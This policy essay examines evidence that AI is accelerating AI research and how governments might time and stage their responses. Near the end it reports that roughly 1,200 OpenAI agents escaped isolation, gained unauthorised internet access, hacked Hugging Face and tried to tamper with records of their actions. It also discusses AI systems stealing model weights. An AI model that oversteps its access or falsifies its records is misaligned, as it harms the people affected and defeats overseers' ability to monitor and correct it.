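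Lines of code can rise even when people become slower. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, although the tasks took longer. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By Anthropic's figures, each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, so the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than before, so some of the remainder is probably code from Claude that Anthropic could not attribute or code that other programs generated automatically, both of which Anthropic mentions.

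The 4x estimate compares work with Claude Mythos Preview to work with no AI. Anthropic asked staff to consider the projects they would have done anyway, which should exclude work like the dashboards in the example above. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think about their current tasks, and so give too high a figure. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4x.

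By October 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

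The doubling between polls could be more informative than the 12x, because the strength of feedback depends on how fast uplift is rising. If staff exaggerated by the same factor each time, the exaggeration would cancel out. But if they now give AI more work they would never have done by hand, the exaggeration may have grown too.

To get the 26% figure, Anthropic had its own models rate its research work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, using Slack messages and other internal records. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 by August, but none had reached level 5, where AI works fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes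 the index as a prototype.

The share of tasks that AI leads can rise without AI taking over any work from people. A company might have 100 research tasks, one of which AI leads. If staff add 34 tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI, and let AI lead them all, the share rises from 1% to 26%, while people still lead 99 tasks. Anthropic uses Claude for such work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been valuable, but they do not mean that Anthropic's research advanced by four years.

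The results of Anthropic's tests of research judgement depend heavily on the choice of cases. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point, asked what they would do next, and had another copy of Claude compare their answers with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement on the fixed set is evidence of progress, but the 64% does not mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

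### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace of progress?

Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had not doubled the company's pace, but the private version left the possibility open. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97x acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

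METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence more severely. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers about productivity. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

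For its November assessment, METR looked mainly at how fast the models were improving, which does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. Either Anthropic had underestimated its older models' scores, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

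METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If so, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase from 1x to 2x, and would have raised the pace to 1.8x on its own. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. How much of the acceleration came from AI rather than other causes is much less certain, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed that year without AI.

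The estimate also depends on models the public cannot see. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's published figures had been at least 1.5x and then 1.7x, and adding newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9x. With only public models, one could still argue that Mythos had brought a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Outsiders who rely on released models may therefore recognise an acceleration months late.

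The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder kinds of work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. Anthropic's redactions prevent anyone outside the company and METR from checking these points.

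METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment and the company's policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In 2025, experts had greatly overestimated how much AI would help programmers, so their forecasts have been both too high and too low.

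### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The announcement is therefore evidence of what AI can complete with help, but does not show how much of researchers' time that help takes or how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

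In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam draws a less dramatic conclusion from the data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He compares the length of real tasks that AI completes with forecasts based on METR's benchmark of task length. At a success rate of 80%, the tasks AI could complete at OpenAI were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and their length grew far more slowly between June and October. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear result that a computer can check, while real work is messier.

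Data from real work also have a selection problem, because staff tend to give better models harder tasks. The success rate for tasks of a given length could therefore stay flat even while the models improve. Testing each new model on the same messy tasks would avoid this.

Naam and METR could both be right. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where progress may be much faster than in ordinary research. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI about how its models perform on real tasks. His evidence therefore does not directly test METR's conclusion.

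In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' product of 0.56 would need to be only 1.8 times as large, but their product of 0.19, which gives labour a weight of one-third, would need to be about 5 times as large. The disagreement may therefore be more about how much human labour matters than about how much AI helps people. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

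### How errors weaken a milestone

An official usually learns of a milestone from a report that could be wrong. In the illustrative example, AI writes most of a developer's code in 97% of futures with a runaway and 60% of those without one. Suppose a study reports this milestone 80% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The probability of a positive report is then:

if a runaway is coming: 0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.785

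if none is coming: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.600

A positive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.785/0.600, or 1.3, compared with 1.6 for the milestone itself. By Bayes' rule, the report raises a 20% prior to 25%, whereas knowing for certain that the milestone had been reached would raise it to 29%.

A negative report has a likelihood ratio of 0.215/0.400, or 0.54, and lowers the probability of a runaway from its prior to about 12%. If we were certain that the milestone had not happened, the probability would fall to 2%. It stays well above zero after a negative report because the study misses a fifth of real cases, and because a runaway could still happen even if AI does not yet write most of the code.

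A second negative report would lower the probability to about 6% if its errors were independent of the first study's. If both studies lost enthusiastic AI users, the second might add almost no evidence, and the probability would stay near 12%.

The next table adds a company eager to announce the milestone. It does so 95% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. As before, the numbers are illustrative and the prior is 20%.

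| Source of information | Likelihood ratio of a positive report | Probability of a runaway after a positive report | After a negative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain knowledge | 1.6 | 29% | 2% |
| Noisy study | 1.3 | 25% | 12% |
| Eager company | 1.1 | 21% | 11% |

The eager company's announcement is almost no evidence that it reached the milestone, since it would probably have made the announcement even if it had not. Its admission that it has not reached the milestone is at least as informative as the study's negative result. But a company's incentives depend on the claim. A high share of AI-written code is good advertising for a company that sells coding tools, while crossing a threshold in its own safety policy brings extra obligations. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled its progress therefore deserves more scrutiny than its admission that lines of code overstate productivity.

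The same calculation shows how much weight METR's 2025 trial deserved as evidence on a different milestone, modest coding uplift. That milestone has a probability of 0.99 if a runaway is coming and 0.90 if none is. An official who took the trial as proof that there was no uplift would have cut the probability of a runaway from 20% to 2%. With the noisy study's error rates, a negative result would have a probability of 0.205 if a runaway is coming and 0.250 if none is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.82, which lowers 20% only to 17%. As evidence about AI companies, the trial probably had a higher error rate than the noisy study, because it studied neither their staff nor their newest models.

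### Why careful measurements arrive late

Trials take longer than company figures because researchers have to recruit people, wait for them to finish their work and analyse the results, whereas a company can count merged lines every day and poll its staff in an afternoon. Developers also release new models while a trial is under way. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and reported six months later that the data were unreliable. In the illustrative example, AI writes most of a developer's code two years before a runaway, so a trial that took a year to confirm this would use up half the lead time.

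Trials also become harder to run as AI improves, because people lose more time by working without it and more of them refuse to. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it, which would stop participants from holding back individual tasks but might make even more of them refuse to join. Comparing the newest model with last year's would be easier for participants, because nobody would have to work without AI.

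AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the trend in its pretrained models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text (lower is better), in late November 2026 and urged other companies to do the same. Such data could show a change of pace without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity, but could not separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips or staff.

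## Counting the cost of acting too early or too late

Careful measurements of AI research automation arrive late, so a government may have to choose a response before it has them. Whether it should risk a false alarm or a miss depends on how much harm a needless response would do and how much good a timely one would do.

### When acting beats doing nothing

Suppose an official is considering a single response, such as a new law. Let *p* be the probability that a runaway is coming, *B* the net benefit of responding if it is, and *C* the cost of responding if it isn't. Compared with doing nothing, responding has an expected value of

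pB − (1 − p)C

which is greater than zero when

p > C/(B + C)

If a needless response would do 1 unit of harm and a timely one would bring 10 units of benefit, an official should act whenever the probability of a runaway exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the probability would have to exceed 50%. So an official who thinks a runaway is unlikely can still have good reason to prepare for one.

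The benefit B counts only the harm that the response prevents, so it is smaller than the harm a runaway would do. A law that companies could easily evade would have little benefit even if the runaway were catastrophic. The threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit, so dividing both by ten leaves it unchanged. A low cost alone therefore does not justify a small measure.

### Choosing a trigger

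The benefit of responding falls as lead time runs out. A government with four years can hire experts, pass a law and negotiate with other countries, while one with three months may manage only emergency orders. For illustration, let the benefit B be 10 if the government responds to modest coding uplift, 8 if it waits until AI writes most of a developer's code, 5 if it waits until AI leads a quarter of research, and 1 if it waits for a sustained doubling of progress.

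Before any milestone has happened, the expected value of a trigger is:

0.2 × (probability of the milestone if a runaway is coming) × B − 0.8 × (its probability if none is coming) × C

The 0.2 is the 20% prior, and the milestone probabilities come from the earlier example. If the trigger is AI writing most of a developer's code and C is 2, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.97 × 8 = 1.55. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.60 × 2 = 0.96, so the expected net gain is 0.59. The table shows the result for each trigger at four values of C. All the numbers are illustrative.

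| Trigger | B | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest coding uplift | 10 | 1.26 | 0.54 | −0.18 | −0.90 |
| AI writes most of a developer's code | 8 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| AI leads about a quarter of research work | 5 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Sustained doubling of progress due to AI | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Best trigger | | Coding uplift | Most code | Quarter of research | Doubling |

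When the cost of a needless response, C, is 1, the best trigger is coding uplift. It causes a false alarm in 720 of 1,000 futures, but the four years of preparation it gives in almost every runaway future outweigh the false alarms. Each increase in C moves the best trigger one milestone later. At a cost of 4, the government should wait for the doubling, mainly because it seldom causes a false alarm, but this trigger is worth only 0.02, barely more than never responding. Above a cost of 4.5, no trigger is worth having.

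The table also shows a limit of the simple rule, which compares responding now only with never responding. An official who follows it will tend to act too soon. When C is 2, coding uplift raises the probability of a runaway to 22%, above the threshold of 2/12, or 17%, so responding then is better than never responding. But waiting until AI writes most of a developer's code is slightly better still, because it avoids a third of the false alarms and gives up only a fifth of the benefit.

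The prior matters as much as C. An observer with a prior of 8% should wait until AI leads a quarter of research even when C is 1, while one with a prior of 50% should respond to coding uplift even when C is 4. People may therefore disagree about when to act even if they agree on how harmful a false alarm would be.

The best trigger also depends on how quickly the benefit falls with less warning. If three months were enough to do half as much good as four years, the doubling would have a B of 5 and would be the best trigger for any cost above about 1.6. Early action could be less effective than the table assumes, since officials who write rules four years ahead have to guess which companies and methods will matter. If that halved the benefit of responding to coding uplift, that trigger would be worth only 0.27 at a cost of 1, and the best trigger would be AI writing most of a developer's code.

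### What a needless response costs

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI research is losing what it would have produced, including defences against AI. Chan and colleagues give the example of systems that find software vulnerabilities, which can help attackers exploit software but can also help defenders repair it. AI forecasting might also help governments anticipate attacks with biological or chemical weapons. Even if no runaway were coming, a restriction would make people safer if it delayed attackers' tools more than defenders' tools, and less safe if it did the opposite.

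Even a warning that restricts nobody has a cost. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* calculates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

A hurried response can also be badly designed. Chan and colleagues warn that fast AI progress could push governments into overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. For example, a law that applied when AI wrote half of a company's code might cover harmless software firms, while an AI company could avoid it by counting its code differently. Such a law raises C by burdening the harmless firms and lowers B by failing to restrain the AI company.

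Passing any law also uses up political capital. A legislature that has just fought over an AI bill may not take up another for years, even if better evidence shows that the first was too weak. Companies that complied with a needless rule will have a good argument against the next one.

The remaining harm is lost credibility, since a false alarm can make people less likely to believe the next one. Suppose that responding to the next alarm would have an expected value of 1, after allowing for the chance that it is also false. If one false alarm made everyone ignore the next, it would add 1 to C. That could raise C from 1 to 2 and move the best trigger from coding uplift to AI writing most of a developer's code. If a false alarm made a response only 10% less likely, it would add 0.1, and the best trigger would stay the same. The weight credibility deserves therefore depends partly on how people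 actually respond after false alarms.

### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where false alarms are common enough to study. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of past warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant.

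That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by interviewing people within a month of a severe storm. The odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 2% lower for each additional percentage point in their county's false-alarm ratio. But the ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. If people in counties with many false alarms didn't notice them, it is unclear why they would respond less. Something else about those counties may explain the difference, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

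Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such loss of response. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States online and matched the answers to five years of county records. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, but respondents estimated about 39%. The actual share of false warnings did not predict whether respondents reported taking action in a past tornado. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

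Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, especially since about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. But the survey data rule out a very large effect. In the first two of the four surveys, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of taking action in a county where all warnings were false, compared with one where none were, runs from about 25% lower to about four times higher. Trainor and colleagues' estimate, extended over the same range, would imply odds 86% lower. The studies also measured different things, since Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm that had just happened, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of older ones.

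A laboratory experiment avoids the differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played managers of a road maintenance company. Each night, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to treat the roads against ice. Treatment cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. By the rule above, C is $1,000 and B is the $4,000 saved by treating, so a manager should treat the roads whenever the chance of freezing exceeds 20%.

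A computer program advised the managers, and the researchers varied how often it recommended treatment on nights that stayed above freezing. According to Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the 354 participants followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions when 38 of 56 recommendations were false than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly below the standard level did not significantly improve compliance, and very low and very high rates both led to worse decisions. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms.

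Together, the studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce credibility somewhat, but not enough to make people ignore later warnings. Missed events can also reduce it. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service. So waiting for certainty doesn't guarantee that people will believe the eventual warning.

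American forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for issuing a tornado warning, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. As a result, they issue fewer false alarms, but they also miss more storms and give residents less notice. Simmons sees merit in the change. However, his study with Sutter found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by similar amounts, which suggests that trading one for the other would save few lives.

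A false alarm about AI could do more harm than a false tornado warning. A household hears many tornado warnings and learns within the hour whether each was right. A government might raise only one or two alarms about AI, and its opponents could cite a mistaken one for years. However, officials can read the evidence behind an alarm, and if forecasters write down their probabilities, officials can check later whether the estimates were reasonable overall.

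### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, doctors found a new strain of influenza among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. One recruit died, but most cases were mild. The United States government decided to vaccinate the whole population.

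Sencer and Millar (2006) explain the reasoning behind the campaign in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Millar ran the campaign. The CDC's experts concluded that a pandemic was possible, that nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and that for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next influenza season. The memo recommending the campaign stated that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". In the decision rule, this amounts to judging C to be much smaller than B.

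The pandemic never came. The campaign had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early data suggested that the disorder was about seven times as common among them as among other people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 extra cases.

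The most persuasive criticism is that the government treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. It had to order the vaccine quickly, because manufacturers grew the virus in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed, which would have delayed production for months. That was no reason to inject the vaccine, and one member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to stockpile the doses and wait. By autumn, officials had seen no spread beyond Fort Dix for months, which was evidence that a pandemic was less likely than they had thought in March.

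The campaign's defenders make a serious case for vaccinating immediately instead of stockpiling. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised the government, maintains in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that the science of the time supported this choice. Sencer and Millar explain that officials expected the virus to spread faster than any vaccination campaign. The quiet summer was not very reassuring, since in 1918 several months had passed between the first American outbreak and the widespread ones. The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate it would have needed almost a year to reach everyone, so vaccination from a stockpile might have come too late for most people.

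Sencer and Millar still prefer overreaction to underreaction when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. They also regret that President Gerald Ford announced the campaign himself, because this made it look political and made it harder to change or stop.

The campaign did damage the government's credibility. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a loss of public confidence and lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines. But this problem differs from the one in the tornado studies, because the campaign appeared to have harmed some people, which gave the public reason to distrust it whether or not the virus spread. Distrust also grew because manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, and because newspapers wrongly reported the cost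 as $1.9 billion. A false alarm that had led only to a stockpile would probably have done much less damage.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company wrote that it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It instead released a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. In November, it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

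Many researchers objected from the start. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others pointed out that withholding a model makes it hard for outsiders to check claims about it. The press reduced the announcement to "too dangerous to release", and sceptics still bring up the episode when an AI company warns about a new model.

The release may simply have been the plan working as intended, since OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment and promised to review it after six months. It can also be read as an admission that the alarm had been false. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe how OpenAI used the time to study misuse with outside researchers and build a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI may also have released the model because the delay was no longer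 achieving much. In August, two Brown University graduates had released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The later record doesn't show that safety warnings lost influence within the industry. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an online service it controlled, and other companies adopted similar restrictions. But these companies also had a commercial reason to restrict access, so their behaviour is weak evidence that safety warnings influenced them. Nobody measured how readily the public believed such warnings before and after GPT-2.

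OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may have been wrong about that model but right about language models in general. GPT-2 did little known harm, but people have used later models for spam, fraud and propaganda. Even if delaying the full model was a mistake, it did little harm, since researchers waited nine months and had smaller versions in the meantime.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It made this commitment well before anyone needed it, then dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead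 on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic backed away from its promise because keeping it had become expensive. In 2023, the company was small and a pause was a distant possibility. By 2026, it had far more revenue to lose, and its models were much closer to the levels that might have required a pause. If this is right, a voluntary trigger is least reliable when it matters, because the company that would lose money by responding can also change the rule.

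Anthropic gave other reasons, including one from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. The decision rule gives this argument some support. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause by every company would do 8 units of good if a runaway were otherwise coming and 2 units of harm if it were not. The pause would be worthwhile if the probability of a runaway exceeded 20%. If a pause by one company did only a tenth of the good and the same harm, the probability would have to exceed 71%. The argument is therefore stronger against a pause by one company than against a rule that binds all of them.

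The company also explained that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Commercial pressure could also have played a part, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

The rewrite is therefore evidence that a commitment weakened, but not that a false alarm weakened it. No prediction had failed, and Anthropic was describing AI as more dangerous than before. The policy had also led Anthropic to take costly action that was less drastic than a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for weapons-related abilities, so it applied stronger security and misuse protections, though it could still sell the model.

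### The dispute over acting before proof

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them unprepared. According to the report, one way to ease the dilemma is to use early warning systems that trigger particular measures when new evidence appears.

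*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence biases policy towards inaction. A high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure and have not happened before, however serious they may be. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that decide what to disclose. The paper points out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

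These precedents show that a demand for evidence can be self-serving, but not that it is mistaken in the case of AI. Scientists in the 1960s already had strong data linking smoking to cancer, whereas nobody has observed an AI runaway. Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they propose starting with regulation that would produce evidence. Their 15 goals include registering models, reporting incidents, assessing risks independently and protecting whistleblowers. If evidence is missing partly because of secrecy, its absence is a poor reason not to ask for it.

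Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to burdensome measures against speculative risks. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with a well-tested theory, and that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither. Those forecasters must rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for restricting what other people may do. The same objection applies to the 20% prior. If nobody can defend 20% over 8% or 50%, a government cannot use the decision rule to choose between triggers.

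*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) adds that drastic measures could make matters worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' security. B in the rule could then be close to zero or even negative, and no probability of a runaway would justify the measure. The paper favours policies that help whether AI advances quickly or slowly, such as stronger cyber defences.

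But a government that refuses to state a probability still has to choose, and if it waits, it is acting as if the probability were below its threshold. When a measure's benefit is high relative to its cost, the threshold may be so low (1% with a B of 10 and a C of 0.1, for example) that the unreliability of the forecasts hardly matters. The objection is much stronger for an expensive restriction, because observers with defensible priors would reach opposite conclusions.

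Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Casper and colleagues that governments should gather evidence to reduce uncertainty. The illustrative table gives a sense of how much that evidence could be worth. If the government could learn for certain, as soon as coding uplift appeared, whether a runaway was coming, it would respond only when necessary and gain 0.2 × 0.99 × 10 = 1.98. Without that knowledge, its best result is 1.26 when C is 1 and 0.23 when C is 3, so knowing would be worth 0.72 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. No real inquiry could provide certainty, but the comparison suggests that evidence is more valuable when the response would be more expensive.

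The two sides disagree most about how much time there will be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. If they are right, delay reduces the benefit of responding only slowly, and governments can wait for better evidence. Those who fear a runaway think AI companies could automate their own research long before the rest of the economy adapts. In that case, responding might no longer help by the time governments had collected the evidence.

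## Matching each response to the strength of the signal

A government can respond to AI research automation in stages, starting before the evidence is complete. After an early milestone, it can take the steps that need few resources and are easy to reverse, and leave the more demanding ones until there is a later or better-confirmed signal.

An illustrative calculation shows what this can gain. Suppose a full response does 3 units of harm if no runaway is coming. In the earlier example with that level of harm, the best single trigger was AI leading a quarter of research work, which was worth 0.23. Now suppose the response is split in two. Reporting and planning begin at modest coding uplift, and do 0.5 units of harm if no runaway is coming and 3 units of good if one is. Restrictions on companies begin only when AI leads a quarter of research work, and do 2.5 units of harm or 4 units of good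 in the same two cases.

reporting and planning: 0.2 × 0.99 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.23

restrictions: 0.2 × 0.95 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.30 × 2.5 = 0.16

The staged response is worth 0.39 in total, about 70% more than the best single trigger. But even an early step with a small burden must do enough good to justify it. If reporting and planning did only 1 unit of good, starting them at coding uplift would lose 0.16.

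### Five steps and when to take them

The table shows one way to stage a response. The probabilities of a runaway come from the worked example and, like the review periods, are illustrative.

| Step | Start when | Cancel when | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Modest coding uplift appears (22%) | The indicators no longer help to tell a runaway from steady progress | Two years |
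| Embedded auditors | AI writes most of a developer's code (29%) | Two generations of models stall at the same point | One year |
| Contingency plans | AI writes most of a developer's code (29%) | Two generations of models stall at the same point | One year, or after any exercise |
| Tighter security | AI leads a quarter of research work (44%) | Tests show that lighter controls are enough | Six months |
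| Limits on the pace of development | Independent evidence confirms that AI leads a quarter of research (61%), or progress doubles (82%) | The confirming evidence turns out to be wrong, or the company meets set safety conditions | Three months |

The threshold for cancelling a step should be lower than the threshold for starting it. Otherwise, auditors would move in and out of a company every few months if the estimate hovered around 29%. In the worked example, two stalled generations of models would lower the probability of a runaway to 12%, which is clearly below the level at which auditors start work.

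Steps that impose little burden can continue until officials cancel them. Limits on development should lapse unless officials renew them, because a heavily burdened company should not have to prove that the danger has passed.

Reporting requirements need the least evidence to justify because companies already hold much of the data. Chan and colleagues note that companies track research spending for budgets and taxes, and probably keep detailed records of computing use to control costs. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. A review after two years could drop indicators that are no longer informative. The share of code that AI writes is an obvious candidate, because it is already above 80% at Anthropic and cannot rise much further.

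An embedded auditor works inside a company and can compare the company's reports with its internal records. GovAI cites two American precedents: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. METR's eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data were a temporary, voluntary version of this arrangement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to place its own staff in AI companies. Auditors who stay for years may grow too close to the company, so the annual review should also cover whether to replace them.

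Preparing a measure and using it should be separate decisions, as the swine flu campaign showed. A contingency plan costs little until someone uses it. It should name who decides, under which legal power, on what evidence and within how many days. GovAI recommends plans for severe job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI systems, along with war games to test how governments would react. It also suggests working out with data-centre operators how to pause particular research workloads, which would do less damage than shutting down a whole data centre.

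Tighter security takes much longer to prepare. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) say companies should be able to stop both well-resourced attackers and their own AI systems from stealing their most important software. They expect this to take years, and most other safety practices to take more than two years. In the worked example, AI writes most of a developer's code only one year before it leads a quarter of research. Companies would therefore have to start three years ahead, at modest coding uplift, to have the protections ready on time.

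Some reasons for tighter security do not depend on a runaway. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. According to GovAI, they gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. GovAI suggests running some evaluations and research systems on networks with no outside connection. This would slow some research, so a review after six months should assess whether less isolation would contain the same models.

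Limits on the pace of development need the strongest evidence. One version in GovAI's paper restricts how much capabilities may increase within a given period. A limit of 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, for example, would still let companies move about twice as fast as they do now, since the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. The limit would have to cover models that companies use only internally, because runaway progress would appear in those first.

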